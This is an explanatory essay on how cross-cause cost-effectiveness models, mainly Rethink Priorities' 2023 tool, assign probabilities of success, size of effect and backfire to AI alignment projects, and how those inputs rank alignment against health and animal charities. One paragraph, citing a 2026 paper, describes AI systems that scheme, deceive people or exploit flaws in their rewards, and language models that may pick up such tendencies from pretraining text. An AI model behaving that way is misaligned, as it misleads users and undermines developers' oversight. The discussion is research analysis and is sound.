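# How cross-cause cost-effectiveness models estimate the tractability of AI alignment work

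## What a model must assume about alignment work

A cross-cause cost-effectiveness model estimates, in a single unit, how much good a sum of money would do in several areas of charity, so that donors can compare them. The usual areas are global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes, which includes work on AI misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, calls an AI system "misaligned" if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Alignment work is the research and engineering meant to prevent this. Cross-cause comparisons now influence where donations go. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has built two such models, runs a fund that pools donations and divides them among health, animal and catastrophe funds.

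To compare alignment work with health work, a modeller needs a figure for alignment's tractability, meaning how much of the problem an additional amount of money or work removes. Researchers have measured much of this effect for some health programmes, but modellers have to assume it for alignment, and their results depend heavily on what they assume.

### What stands behind a bednet estimate

Charity researchers often use insecticide-treated bednets, which protect sleepers from malaria, as a benchmark. In *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, estimates what a $1 million grant for nets would achieve in Uganda. It costs about $22 for each additional child under five to sleep under a net, so the grant protects roughly 45,000 children for about two years. Without nets, 0.64% of these children would die each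 year from malaria or from causes it contributes to, and nets cut that rate by 51%. The grant therefore averts about 290 deaths, at about $3,400 each. GiveWell then makes further adjustments, including one of 32% for money that other funders would otherwise have spent on nets, which bring the cost to about $5,000 per death averted.

Trials support the most important number in that chain, the effect of the net. GiveWell starts from a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which net distribution reduced malaria cases by 45%, and adjusts for changes since then, such as mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. Deaths fell in trials too, and the review article *Essential interventions for child health* cites a figure of about 5.5 lives saved a year for every 1,000 children protected. *African Malaria Control Programs Deliver ITNs* (Eisele and Steketee, 2011) adds some evidence from ordinary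 use, discussing household surveys from many countries in which child mortality fell substantially as net coverage rose.

GiveWell's estimates still involve judgement. Its confidence intervals express its staff's own sense of their uncertainty, and it admits to having paid too little attention to checking past predictions against results. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* lists among GiveWell's mistakes the assumption that only 5% of people would get nets from other sources if there were no campaign. *Malaria Consortium — ITN Campaign in Ondo State, Nigeria, 2025* puts the equivalent figure for children at 28%. These corrections are real but modest. The widest of the Ugandan intervals, the one for malaria mortality, moves the result between 8 and 21 times the value of giving people cash.

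Alignment work has no counterpart to the 45%. Suppose a research group finds a better way to detect deception by AI systems, a large developer adopts it, and humanity survives to 2060. Survival would not show whether the project averted extinction or extinction was never going to happen, because there is no control group and extinction can happen at most once. Experts also disagree about the size of the threat. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some think a loss of human control over AI is implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as severe as human extinction, and it remains unclear whether existing research on misalignment will suffice as systems become more capable.

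### Putting the benefits in one unit

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Existential risk is wider because it also includes outcomes where people survive but humanity permanently loses its long-term potential, for instance through a collapse from which it never recovers. Writers often say "existential risk" when they mean extinction risk, a habit Muñoz Morán complains about in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. Confusing the two can distort a model's calculations. A permanent tyranny over eight billion living people would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not take away all their remaining years of life, so a modeller who counts those years as the loss should multiply them by the risk of extinction alone.

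The common unit is usually the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy human life lost to early death, illness or disability. Models count the DALYs, or their equivalent, that a project averts per $1,000. To include animals, they need a moral weight, the value given to an animal's welfare relative to a human's. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* derives this weight from an animal's lifespan and its welfare range, which is the difference between the best and worst states the animal can be in at a given time. If a model counts only human lives in its estimate for alignment, moral weights don't affect that estimate, but they can determine whether alignment ranks above or below a campaign for caged hens.

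A bednet campaign will almost certainly have some effect, whereas an alignment project may have none, do a great deal of good, or do harm. Modellers usually reduce these possible outcomes to their expected value, which is their average weighted by probability. The formula below calculates this average.

### The general formula

In a talk on this kind of modelling, Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, breaks a project's influence on risk into the chance that it has any effect, the chance that the effect is good and how large it then is, and the chance that the project makes matters worse. The payoff and the cost complete the calculation. With a separate symbol for the size of the harm, the whole thing fits on one line:

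**expected benefit per dollar = p × [q × s − (1 − q) × h] × R × V ÷ C**

- **p** is the probability of effect: the chance that the project changes the level of risk at all, for better or worse.
- **q** is the chance that the effect, if there is one, is good. What is left over, 1 − q, is the chance of backfire, in which a project meant to lower the risk raises it.
- **s** is the share of the risk that the project removes if it goes well.
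- **h** is the share that it adds if it backfires.
- **R** is the risk of extinction from AI during the period that the project can influence, as it would stand without the project.
- **V** is the value of avoiding extinction, here in DALYs.
- **C** is the cost in dollars.

The bracket gives the average proportional change in risk, assuming that the project has some effect. Multiplying by p allows for the chance that it has none. Multiplying by R then converts the proportional change into an absolute change in the chance of extinction, which researchers often state in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A donor can learn little from s alone, because removing a tenth of the risk lowers the chance of extinction by 100 basis points if the risk is 10%, but by only one basis point if it is 0.1%.

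The minus sign in the bracket accounts for the possibility that AI work might backfire. This is a large difference from the bednet calculation, since nobody seriously expects nets to increase malaria. Clatterbuck tentatively gives the example of a pause in AI development that lets nefarious actors get ahead. The project has a positive expected value only if q is greater than h ÷ (s + h). The chance of helping must therefore be above one in two if the harm and benefit would be equally large, and above one in three if the harm would be half the size of the benefit.

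### Why persistence belongs in V

V looks like a constant of nature, and it is nothing of the kind. Muñoz Morán builds the value of the future year by year. Each year of human life has some value, and the modeller multiplies it by the chance that humanity survives long enough to see it:

**V = (1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …**

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the values of successive years, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the extinction risks in those years. If value and risk stay constant, the sum is roughly one year's value divided by one year's risk. A constant risk of 1% a year therefore makes the future worth about 100 years of human life at today's level, and a risk of 0.1% makes it worth about 1,000.

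Persistence, meaning how long a change in risk or the value it protects will last, enters the formula through this sum. In the simplest case, it is the length of the future that a project protects. People saved from AI may die in the next catastrophe, in which case the project gave them only the years in between. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of David Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward* concludes that pessimism about risk in general can weaken the case for reducing any one risk, because if humanity is in constant danger, it probably has a short future to lose. R and V can both be large if, for example, the "time of perils" hypothesis is true, meaning that the danger is high now but will be much lower for those who get through it.

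The reduction in risk may also outlast the period that R covers. Survivors then face smaller yearly risks afterwards, which lengthens their expected future, and a modeller using the one-line formula has to add that gain to V. If the effect fades before the period ends, s should be smaller. Rethink Priorities' account of its 2023 model assumes that a project may change the risk over a few decades but has no permanent effect on it.

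### An example with invented numbers

This example uses made-up round numbers. A project costs $1 billion. It has a 10% chance of affecting the risk at all, and any effect has an 80% chance of being good. A good effect removes 1% of the risk, and a bad one adds 0.5%. The risk of extinction from AI over the period is 5%. Avoiding extinction preserves 100 years of healthy life for eight billion people, or 800 billion DALYs.

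The bracket comes to 0.8 × 1% − 0.2 × 0.5%, which is 0.7%. Multiplying by the 10% probability of effect gives 0.07%, and 0.07% of a 5% risk is 0.0035 percentage points. Applied to 800 billion DALYs, that reduction averts 28 million, and dividing by the cost gives 28 DALYs per $1,000. By comparison, if averting a child's death saves 60 healthy years (another round number), GiveWell's figure of $5,000 per death averted is equivalent to 12 DALYs per $1,000, leaving aside the other benefits of nets.

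So the invented project beats bednets by a little more than two to one. It takes very little to change that:

| Change to the example | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| Probability of effect 1% instead of 10% | 2.8 |
| Good and bad effects both ten times smaller | 2.8 |
| Chance of a good effect 50% instead of 80% | 10 |
| The same, and a backfire adds 1% to the risk | 0 |
| The same, and a backfire adds 1.5% to the risk | −10 |
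| Benefit lasts 20 years instead of 100 | 5.6 |
| Benefit lasts 1,000 years instead of 100 | 280 |

Because the formula is mostly multiplication, errors compound. A modeller who overestimates the probability of an effect, its size and the length of the benefit by a factor of ten each will overestimate the result by a factor of a thousand. If the future that the project protects is worth having, only the probability and size of a backfire can make the estimate negative.

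The 28 and the 12 are also not directly comparable, although they share a unit. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* notes the difficulty of comparing estimates from models with very different levels of uncertainty. In the example, the $1 billion has a 1 in 25,000 chance of averting an extinction and a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing one, so it will almost certainly do neither.

Modellers try to show this spread with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they run the model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated distributions and look at the range of results. Rethink Priorities' 2023 model makes 150,000 draws, and each draw also randomly determines whether the project works, fails or backfires. At the odds in the example, 150,000 draws would contain about six averted extinctions and perhaps one caused by the project, far too few to give a stable average. Another weakness, which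 Rethink Priorities acknowledges, is that the model draws each input independently of the others. If projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity had most to lose, the true expected value could be negative even though every input looked reasonable by itself.

### One project's chances and the whole field's

p is the probability that one project with a particular budget changes the level of risk, given what everyone else is doing. It is easily confused with the probability that researchers will solve alignment, which is a much broader claim.

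The two probabilities can differ widely. Someone might be 90% confident that researchers will solve alignment and still give a particular grant a 1% chance of mattering, because other laboratories and institutes would solve it without the grant. Someone else might think the field will probably fail, yet give a project a good chance of reducing the risk slightly. Optimism about the field enters the formula through R. If others are likely to solve the problem, the remaining risk is small, and an extra project has less to remove. A high probability that alignment goes well therefore lowers the estimated value of additional alignment work. GiveWell applies the same reasoning in its Ugandan estimate when it subtracts 32% for money that other funders would have supplied.

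A high p doesn't by itself mean that a project is likely to help, because p includes harmful effects as well as helpful ones. The chance that a project succeeds is p × q, which is 8% in the example.

A modeller has some freedom in dividing the credit between p and s. Almost any published paper changes something, so one could set p close to 100% and make s tiny, or count only sizeable effects and set p low. A 10% chance of removing 1% of the risk has the same expected value as a certainty of removing 0.1%, but a model that allows for a donor's aversion to the risk of achieving nothing will score them differently. A probability of effect also means very little without a budget, so p and C should come from the same project. A $1 billion programme has more chances to matter than a $1 million grant does.

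### Success, size and persistence

The cost is usually the easiest input to know. R is fiercely disputed, but it is a claim about AI, and it applies to every project that works on the same risk over the same period. The assumptions about alignment work itself concern success (p and q), size (s and h) and persistence (within V), and these are the ones to look for in any published estimate. They can be hard to see. A price in dollars per basis point, for instance, depends on the product of R, success and size, so a reader cannot tell from it whether its author thought the work would probably have a small effect or had a slim chance of a large one. The price also leaves out persistence, which enters only when someone decides what a basis point of extinction risk is worth.

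## The project inputs in Rethink Priorities' 2023 model

Rethink Priorities released its 2023 model as a public web tool for assessing single projects. (Its 2026 model evaluates funds instead, partly because, according to Rethink Priorities, many donors give through them.) Users of the 2023 model set the chance of success and the size of the effect separately, so anyone can see what an estimate assumes about alignment work. The tool comes with templates, which are projects with default inputs that users can keep or change. Two of them concern AI misalignment, one for a megaproject costing billions of dollars and one for a small-scale project.

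### One run of the simulation

Each run simulates one future for humanity and compares how it goes with and without the project. The example below follows a single run of the megaproject. The odds in steps 2 and 3 are the template's defaults, and the other numbers are invented.

1. The model draws a value for each input from the distribution that the user has chosen. Suppose it draws a cost of $15 billion, a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction from AI over the next 30 years, and an effect size of one tenth of that risk.
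2. It decides at random whether the project has any effect. The chance is 2.7%, and in all other runs the project achieves nothing. Suppose this run is one of the 2.7%.
3. It decides whether the effect is good or bad, with a 70% chance of good. Suppose it is good.
4. It changes the yearly risk in proportion, here from 0.5% to 0.45%. A backfire would have raised it to 0.515%.
5. It decides whether extinction occurs, with and without the project. Over 30 years the chance of extinction falls from 14.0% to 12.7%, so there is only about a 1 in 75 chance that the project makes the difference. Otherwise humanity survives in both versions or dies out in both. The model also covers catastrophes that kill many people without causing extinction.
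6. It counts the difference in years of human life. A project that averts an extinction gets credit for the years that follow, up to a default cutoff of a thousand years. If it causes one, the model subtracts those years, and if it makes no difference, the run counts as zero.

The model averages 150,000 such runs and reports the result in DALYs averted per $1,000. A developer explained that cost per DALY, the more familiar measure, works badly here because it is infinite in every run where the project does nothing.

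Multiplying each result by the odds would give the same average as making random decisions. The team chose to randomise so that users can see how often a project achieves nothing, which some donors care about a great deal. However, randomising makes the average noisy. If a user extends the model into the far future, the average of 150,000 runs swings between positive and negative, and it stabilises only after billions of runs. Some imagined futures are so much larger than others that the most extreme run can outweigh all the rest, and the project may backfire in that run. A developer estimated that if projects backfire in a quarter of cases, about a quarter of these averages could be negative.

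One commenter asked why the team simulated the results instead of calculating their whole distribution exactly. The team had preferred simulation at the outset because it places fewer limits on how a model can develop. Michael Dickens, who helped build the tool as a contractor, also thought of calculating the distribution exactly and later wrote code to do so in his spare time, but converting the model would have taken a long time. As a compromise, another commenter proposed calculating the project's effect on the odds of extinction exactly and simulating only the value of avoiding it.

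### What the templates assume

One user of the tool recorded the megaproject's defaults as a budget of $8–28 billion, a 97.3% chance of no effect, a 70% chance that any effect is good, and a backfire 30% as large as the benefit. The defaults therefore use 30% for both the chance that an effect is harmful and the size of the harm relative to the benefit.

| Outcome for the level of risk | Chance | Runs out of 150,000 |
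|---|---|---|
| No change | 97.3% | 145,950 |
| Risk falls | 1.89% | 2,835 |
| Risk rises | 0.81% | 1,215 |

One commenter described the template differently, giving the budget as $8–20 billion. The team said at the time that it would probably update some templates, so the range may have changed, or the commenter may have made a mistake. The difference matters little, because lowering the midpoint from $18 billion to $14 billion would raise the estimated benefit per dollar by less than a third. The same commenter gave the project's chance of success as 3%, which is the chance of any effect (2.7%) rounded up. The chance of success is 1.9%.

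The effect size is harder to determine. Another user quoted the app as saying that a successful intervention "reduces absolute existential risk by a factor between 0.001 and 0.05" before it becomes obsolete. The user didn't name the template, but it is probably a megaproject, because the range a commenter quoted for the small-scale AI project, 0.000001 to 0.000055, is about a thousand times lower. "Existential" here means extinction, since the team confirmed that the model covers extinction and lesser catastrophes but no other outcomes as bad as extinction. Rethink Priorities gives the duration only as "a few decades".

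The quoted sentence can be read in two ways. "Absolute" suggests percentage points, so a successful megaproject would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 to 5 points, or 10 to 500 basis points. "By a factor" suggests a share of the existing risk, which fits Rethink Priorities' practice of measuring effectiveness by the proportional reduction in yearly risk. On this reading, if the risk is 5%, the project would lower it by 0.5 to 25 basis points.

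The model's output fits the absolute reading better. One user's run of the megaproject gave 154 DALYs per $1,000, or about 2.8 billion DALYs for $18 billion. Keeping eight billion people alive for a thousand years would be worth 8 trillion DALYs, so this result implies that the project lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.035 percentage points on average. At the default odds of success, a project that succeeded would have to lower it by about two percentage points, which is well inside the absolute range. On the proportional reading, even a reduction at the top of the range would be large enough only if the risk from AI were above 40%. The user therefore probably enters an absolute reduction, which the model converts into a proportional change in each year's risk. This check is rough because it leaves out lesser catastrophes and assumes that the population stays at its present size.

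If a success is worth two points, the project averts about 57 extinctions and causes seven in 150,000 runs. Those are enough events for a fairly stable average, as long as the thousand-year cutoff keeps any one extinction from counting for vastly more than another. The counts are also consistent with the same user's observation that the project made no difference in more than 99.6% of runs.

The commenter who spoke of a 3% chance of success also claimed that the megaproject reduces existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century. The quoted defaults can't produce this figure as an average, whether it is absolute or relative, because even the top of the effect range, 5%, multiplied by the 2.7% chance of any effect gives only 0.135%. The 0.6% would make sense as the effect of a project that has already succeeded, but it is about 17 times too high as an average over successes and failures.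 Another user noticed that the calculation left out backfires, but including them would make only a small difference.

### Which inputs matter most

In the general formula, p is 2.7%, q is 70% and h is 0.3 × s. The bracket comes to 0.7s − 0.09s, or 0.61s, and multiplying by p gives 0.0165s. On average, the megaproject achieves about one sixtieth of what it would if it were certain to succeed. The table shows how this average changes with the inputs.

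| Change to the megaproject's defaults | Average effect (default = 1) |
|---|---|
| No chance of backfire; the bad effects become no effect | 1.15 |
| Backfire as large as the benefit | 0.66 |
| Backfire three times as large as the benefit | −0.33 |
| Chance that an effect is good 50% instead of 70% | 0.57 |
| Chance of any effect 10% instead of 2.7% | 3.7 |
| Chance of any effect 5%, chance that it is good 50% | 1.06 |

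The backfire inputs reduce the project's expected value by only 13%. For the average to turn negative, a backfire would have to do more than 2.3 times as much harm as a success does good. A donor who cares only about expected value will focus on the 97.3% and the effect size, but one who especially dislikes doing harm will care much more about the 1,215 runs in which the risk rises.

The megaproject's 2.7% chance of having an effect looks low beside the figures in a companion report that Laura Duffy wrote for Rethink Priorities. She models twelve scenarios for a $100 million project to reduce existential risk, giving it either a 20% or a 90% chance of having an effect, and either a 55% or a 90% chance that the effect is good. Her project is thus at least seven times as likely to have an effect, with around a hundredth of the megaproject's budget. Duffy admits that these probabilities are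 "pretty high", even in the conservative scenarios. But her projects also reduce risk far less when they succeed. In the most cautious scenarios, a success removes between 0.05 and 0.5 basis points of risk, compared with 10 to 500 for the megaproject on the absolute reading. The higher chance of success roughly offsets the smaller effect, so the averages are close: 0.2 basis points per $1 billion in her least favourable scenario, and about the same for the megaproject if a success is worth two percentage points.

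### Why the developers chose low odds

A commenter objected that one could surely do better than a 3% chance of success with more than $8 billion. A developer replied that the team was "somewhat bearish" about whether money alone can solve problems. Alignment may be so difficult that no amount of money will solve it, especially given how fast AI is developing, or easy enough that others will solve it without the project. Even if the difficulty lies in between, someone still has to get the solution adopted, and the developer called the politics of this "extremely daunting". Much would also depend on whose money it was, since a billionaire with no connection to the AI world might find it harder to recruit experts and win cooperation than insiders or the federal government would.

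The probabilities of conditions like these multiply. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the problem is hard enough to need the project but not too hard for it, a 30% chance that the project then finds a solution, and a 30% chance that AI companies adopt it. The project would have a 2.7% chance of success, though the team did not derive its figure this way. With 50% at each step, the chance would be 12.5%, so people who disagree only moderately about each condition can reach very different overall estimates.

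The reply justifies low odds of solving alignment better than it justifies low odds of having any effect. An $8 billion programme that fails to solve the problem could still reduce the risk slightly by finding a dangerous flaw in one company's safeguards, or by training researchers who later do useful work elsewhere. It could also fail in ways that increase the risk. The developer partly accepted this, conceding that the chance of an impact could plausibly be somewhat higher, and the chance that the impact is good lower, because a few billion dollars is likely to "shake things up". The last row of the table shows that such a revision might hardly change the average effect but raise the chance of backfire from 0.8% to 2.5%, which would matter mainly to donors who are averse to causing harm.

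Another commenter questioned whether a project could ever have exactly no effect, since a very small effect seems more realistic. A developer answered that "no effect" meant that the project had averted no disaster, even if it had changed the probability of one. The 97.3% can't mean this, because the project would then avert or cause a disaster in 2.7% of runs, and the user's record shows a difference in fewer than 0.4%. The developer was probably describing the outcome of a run. The commenter was eventually satisfied with the design, because a user who dislikes the zero can raise the chance of an effect and reduce its size to match.

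One complaint about the small-scale template is that the values in its range, 0.000001 to 0.000055, are too small. Read as absolute reductions in risk, they are 0.01 to 0.55 basis points, and whether that is pessimistic depends on the budget. A $10 million project that was certain to reduce risk by 0.1 basis points would be very cost-effective, reducing it fifty times as much per dollar as the average in Duffy's least favourable scenario.

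A harder objection to answer was that the megaproject was more likely to have no effect than the small-scale project. The commenter who noticed this expected more money to make a project less likely to have no effect, and more likely to either succeed or backfire. A developer agreed and said that the team would probably update some of the templates. The developer could have defended the inputs by pointing out that the megaproject's successes are about a thousand times larger, and that a project is less likely to have a large effect than a small one. But then "no effect" would mean something different in each template, and users couldn't compare the two percentages.

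### How alignment work could backfire

Rethink Priorities justifies the chance of backfire only in general terms. The team says that for certain kinds of intervention, any project that might reduce the risk also seems able to increase it, and that the chance of this is "nontrivial" for AI.

Clatterbuck argues that the more an action changes the way a system works, the less predictable its results are, and that people reacting to one another make prediction harder still. It is fairly easy to predict what will happen if someone gives a hospital protective equipment, but a measure meant to prevent nuclear war might make war more likely because of how the governments involved respond. Her example of an AI pause that helps nefarious actors is similar, because the outcome depends on what other people do when the careful developers stop.

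She also ranks a few kinds of AI work, though she stresses that the ranking is speculative. She considers governance and evaluations fairly safe, a pause somewhat riskier, and designing new "agentic" capabilities, which let AI systems act more independently, riskier still. Agentic work could backfire because a method that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful, so companies may release them sooner and give them more to do. If the ranking is even roughly right, a single backfire figure for all misalignment work is too coarse. A megaproject that spent billions on evaluations should have a higher q than one that spent the same amount on building agents.

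Publishing research could also do harm. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that talk about AI can be self-fulfilling. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, language models learn from internet text, including safety research on AI systems that scheme, deceive people or exploit flaws in how their developers reward them. A model may learn to behave like the systems described, and later training may have difficulty overwriting tendencies acquired so early. A project that published a lot about deceptive AI could therefore make deception a little more likely. Text about well-behaved systems could presumably help in the same way.

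These arguments make it reasonable to set q below 100%, but they don't establish whether it should be 70% or 90%. They offer even less support for the assumption that a backfire is 30% as large as a success. If a pause gave a reckless developer the lead, the harm might well exceed the benefit its supporters had hoped for. Users also can't give harmful effects a separate distribution. When a commenter asked for this, one of the model's developers agreed that separate settings would be more realistic, but said the team had chosen to have fewer settings and wasn't sure the change would affect the results much.

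### Inputs that ought to move together

The model draws its inputs independently, so it can't represent a link between, for example, the chance of backfire and how fast humanity colonises space. Rethink Priorities warns that such a link could make the expected value of reducing risk "massively negative".

With the megaproject's defaults, the link would have to be very strong to make the expected value negative. Suppose that one future in ten is worth 1,000 units and each of the others is worth one unit. If 30% of effects are harmful in every future, the project has a positive expected value. If 90% are harmful in the valuable futures and about 23% in the rest, the overall share is still 30%, but the expected value is negative. Because a backfire is only 30% as large as a success, the sign can change only if more than 77% of effects are harmful in the valuable futures. If backfires were as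 large as successes, anything above 50% could be enough. The team proposes no specific reason to expect such a strong link, and concludes that without one, independent draws may be the best option.

A more likely connection is the difficulty of alignment, which, in the developers' defence of their low odds, affects both the risk and the project's chance of making a difference. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, moderately hard or very hard, with extinction risks of 1%, 10% and 40% respectively. The project can affect the risk only in the middle case, where it has an 8.1% chance of doing so. Its overall chance is then 2.7%, as in the template, and the average risk is 17%. If a user treats the effect as a share of the risk, independent draws would combine the 2.7% with the 17%, although the project acts only on a risk of 10%. The estimate would be 70% too high. If the project could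 help only in the very hard case, the estimate would be less than half the correct value.

The ends of each range also need care. Rethink Priorities found that rare combinations of extreme values accounted for much of the expected value, even for fairly straightforward projects, and acknowledges that the boundaries may be somewhat arbitrary. For the effect range of 0.001 to 0.05, the average is about 0.0125 if the draws are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Quadrupling the upper limit triples the average, while dividing the lower limit by four reduces it by only a quarter. The project's expected value therefore depends heavily on a guess about its largest possible effect.

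### The standing of the defaults

The team had intended its defaults to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion, but it could not agree on what they should be and decided to distance itself from them. A developer later described the defaults as team members' best guesses, which they had not always reached by a "principled or systematic" process. The thousand-year cutoff was a compromise.

One commenter noticed that a project to prevent natural disasters came out about as cost-effective as the two AI projects, although many people think natural disasters are extremely unlikely to cause extinction. The commenter took this as a reason to put very little trust in the defaults for existential risk. A developer agreed that users should trust the defaults very little, but saw nothing obviously wrong with this result. Most of the natural disaster project's benefit came from preventing smaller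 disasters, which the model also counts.

Telling users to change the numbers only helps if they have better ones. Another commenter predicted that many users would keep the defaults, including some of the people Rethink Priorities most wanted to influence, and suggested paying researchers to propose values and explain them. The developer called this a fair criticism. It also applied to Rethink Priorities itself, which planned to use the model to help assess its own potential research projects. The developer suggested offering several sets of defaults, representing different people's views, that users could switch between. This would show users how much the answer depends on whom they believe, though each set would still need some evidence to support it.

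## How those inputs rank alignment against health and animal work

With the default inputs, the AI misalignment megaproject averts about seven times as many DALYs per $1,000 as a health programme that only just qualifies for GiveWell funding, and about a fifth as many as campaigns for chickens. These figures come from the user who recorded the megaproject's defaults and the outputs for other templates. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest scores when the tool accounts for risk aversion by giving extra weight to bad outcomes, to the chance of making no difference, or to poorly known odds.

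| Project | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Runs with no effect | Range under risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 1.7 | 0% | 1 to 2 |
| GiveWell's funding bar | 21 | 0% | 16 to 21 |
| Shrimp campaigns | 7.8 | 81% | 0 to 8 |
| Chicken campaigns | 719 | 19% | 221 to 717 |
| Nanotechnology safety megaproject | 73 | over 99.9% | −10 to 73 |
| Portfolio of biological risk projects | 132 | over 99.9% | 0 to 132 |
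| AI misalignment megaproject | 154 | over 99.6% | −56 to 154 |

One person got these results from a tool whose developers had declined to endorse its defaults. That user regarded the inputs for the catastrophe projects as placeholders and put little weight on the results.

The health figures are rough too. The tool takes estimates from GiveWell and others and puts a range around them, rather than modelling health programmes itself. A commenter noticed that its figure for cash transfers was well above the 1.2 DALYs per $1,000 that the team had worked out from GiveWell's numbers. A developer at Rethink Priorities replied that the health values were probably accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

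The tool also counts different kinds of benefits for different causes. It credits an alignment project with up to a thousand years of human life but leaves out the long-run effects of a health programme. Another commenter gave the example of cash transfers, which by one estimate add $2.50 to the local economy for every dollar given. The developers had deliberately counted only the benefits that people usually claim for each cause, because including side effects would have made the results depend even more on the modeller's choices. This is a reasonable way to keep the model manageable, but it probably tilts the comparison towards alignment.

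### Why so few runs show a difference

The megaproject's chance of having no effect is set at 97.3%, but it made no difference in more than 99.6% of runs. The second figure is higher because a project can change the level of risk without changing what happens.

Out of 150,000 runs, the project changes the risk in about 4,050 and the outcome in fewer than 600, so at most one in seven changes in risk affects the outcome. If a success lowers the chance of extinction by about two percentage points, as the output suggests, the project averts or causes extinction in around 64 of the runs where the outcome changes, and a lesser catastrophe in any others.

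The user was surprised by the 99.6% because they had assumed that a project nearly as large as the Manhattan Project would surely have some effect in more than 10% of possible worlds. If "effect" means a change in the level of risk, the assumption conflicts with the 2.7% input, and raising that input to 10% would raise the project's estimate to 570 DALYs per $1,000. If "effect" means a different outcome, the assumption is a much stronger claim, because the project would have to change the chance of a catastrophe by at least ten percentage points on average, including cases where it failed.

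The average depends on a handful of runs. The tool can recalculate it without the most extreme ones. Discarding the most extreme 0.1% of runs lowers the megaproject's score from 154 to 27, and discarding the most extreme 1% lowers it to zero.

### How far the inputs could move

The megaproject's expected value is proportional to its chance of having any effect, because runs without an effect count as zero. With everything else fixed, that chance would have to fall from 2.7% to about 0.37% for the megaproject to match GiveWell's bar (2.7% × 21 ÷ 154), or rise to about 12.6% to match chicken campaigns (2.7% × 719 ÷ 154). The table gives the equivalent figures for the other inputs, changed one at a time.

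| Input | Default | Value that ties with GiveWell's bar | Value that ties with chicken campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any effect | 2.7% | 0.37% | 12.6% |
| Chance that an effect is good | 70% | 29.5% | none; 100% gives only 252 DALYs |
| Harm from a backfire, relative to a success | 0.3 | 2.1 | none; zero gives only 177 DALYs |
| Size of good and bad effects (default = 1) | 1 | 0.14 | 4.7 |
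| Midpoint of the budget | $18 billion | $132 billion | $3.9 billion |

A donor can't rank alignment above chicken welfare just by being more optimistic about backfire. The project has to be several times more likely to work, more powerful or cheaper. Alignment's lead over health seems to stay large when only one input changes, but several moderate changes together can almost eliminate it. Halving the chance of an effect, halving the size of effects and making a backfire as harmful as a success is helpful would together lower the score to 25, just above GiveWell's bar of 21.

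The break-even chance of an effect also depends on the health figure, which is uncertain. The user recorded a range of 11 to 42 for GiveWell's bar, which puts that chance between 0.19% and 0.74%.

The megaproject's expected value falls to zero when the chance of a good effect is about 23% (0.3 ÷ 1.3), or 50% if a backfire does as much harm as a success does good.

This assumes that the benefit from averting lesser catastrophes responds to the inputs in the same way as the benefit from averting extinction, which it should if the same inputs govern both. Rethink Priorities describes a project as lowering or raising the chance of both kinds of event, and measures both in years of human life. If the project has no effect in a given run, both benefits are zero, so halving the chance of an effect halves their sum. The 23% also holds for the sum if a backfire is 30% as large as a success in both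 cases. Only a separate probability of success for lesser catastrophes would break the proportionality.

The 23% break-even is approximate because the project changes the risk in each year, and yearly risks don't sum exactly to the total risk. A backfire 30% as large in yearly terms can therefore be slightly less than 30% as large over several decades. In the earlier example, with a yearly risk of 0.5% for 30 years, it is 29.7% as large, and the break-even would still round to 23%.

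### How much a hen counts

The chicken figure of 719 depends on moral weights at least as heavily as the megaproject's figure depends on its chance of success. The tool multiplies the suffering a campaign prevents by the probability that hens are sentient and by their capacity for welfare relative to a human's. Halving either factor halves the figure.

In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), Duffy considers two sets of weights. In the main set, she assumes that hens are about 90% likely to be sentient and, if they are, that their welfare range is probably between 0.02 and 1 times a human's, averaging 0.29. The alternative is a range of 0.01 to 0.04. In her calculations, the lower weights reduce the benefit of campaigns against cages from 1,132 DALYs per $1,000 to 73, still nearly four times her figure for bednets.

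The same reduction would cut the tool's 719 for chicken campaigns to about 46, below the megaproject's 154 but above GiveWell's bar. If the tool's default weights are close to Duffy's main set, chicken campaigns and the megaproject would tie at an average welfare range of about 0.06. In that case, chickens would rank first for someone who thinks a hen's best and worst experiences matter a tenth as much as a human's, and alignment would rank first for someone who thinks they matter a fiftieth as much.

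Other doubts about the campaigns matter less. Duffy had already assumed that they had become 20% to 60% less cost-effective since a 2019 estimate, and a further halving would leave the tool's figure at about 360. A commenter, surprised that chickens ranked above all other animals, wondered whether further campaigns would achieve much less than past ones, which the model would not capture. Duffy agreed that estimating how many animals each campaign affects would be better than starting from the size of the whole population.

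### Why 150,000 runs can give the wrong sign

With the thousand-year cutoff, the megaproject's average is noisy but usable. If 150,000 runs contain about 57 extinctions averted and seven caused, the difference between those counts will typically vary by about eight through chance alone. Another user with the same settings might easily get 130 or 180 DALYs instead of 154.

In the model, people can settle space after the cutoff. They spread in every direction at a constant speed, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. The total number of years lived grows with roughly the fourth power of time, so a future that lasts ten times as long contains about 10,000 times as much life and is worth vastly more.

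Suppose, for example, that one future in 10,000 is worth a million times as much as each of the others. These rare futures then account for 99% of the expected value. But in a batch of 150,000 runs, the value of the future affects the result only in the 64 or so runs where the project averts or causes an extinction. The chance that any of those 64 involves a rare future is below 1%, so nearly every batch leaves out almost all the value. If a batch does include one rare future, that single run determines the batch's average, which will be far too high if the project averted the extinction and enormously negative if the project caused it. With the megaproject's defaults, the project causes the extinction rather than averting it about one time in nine.

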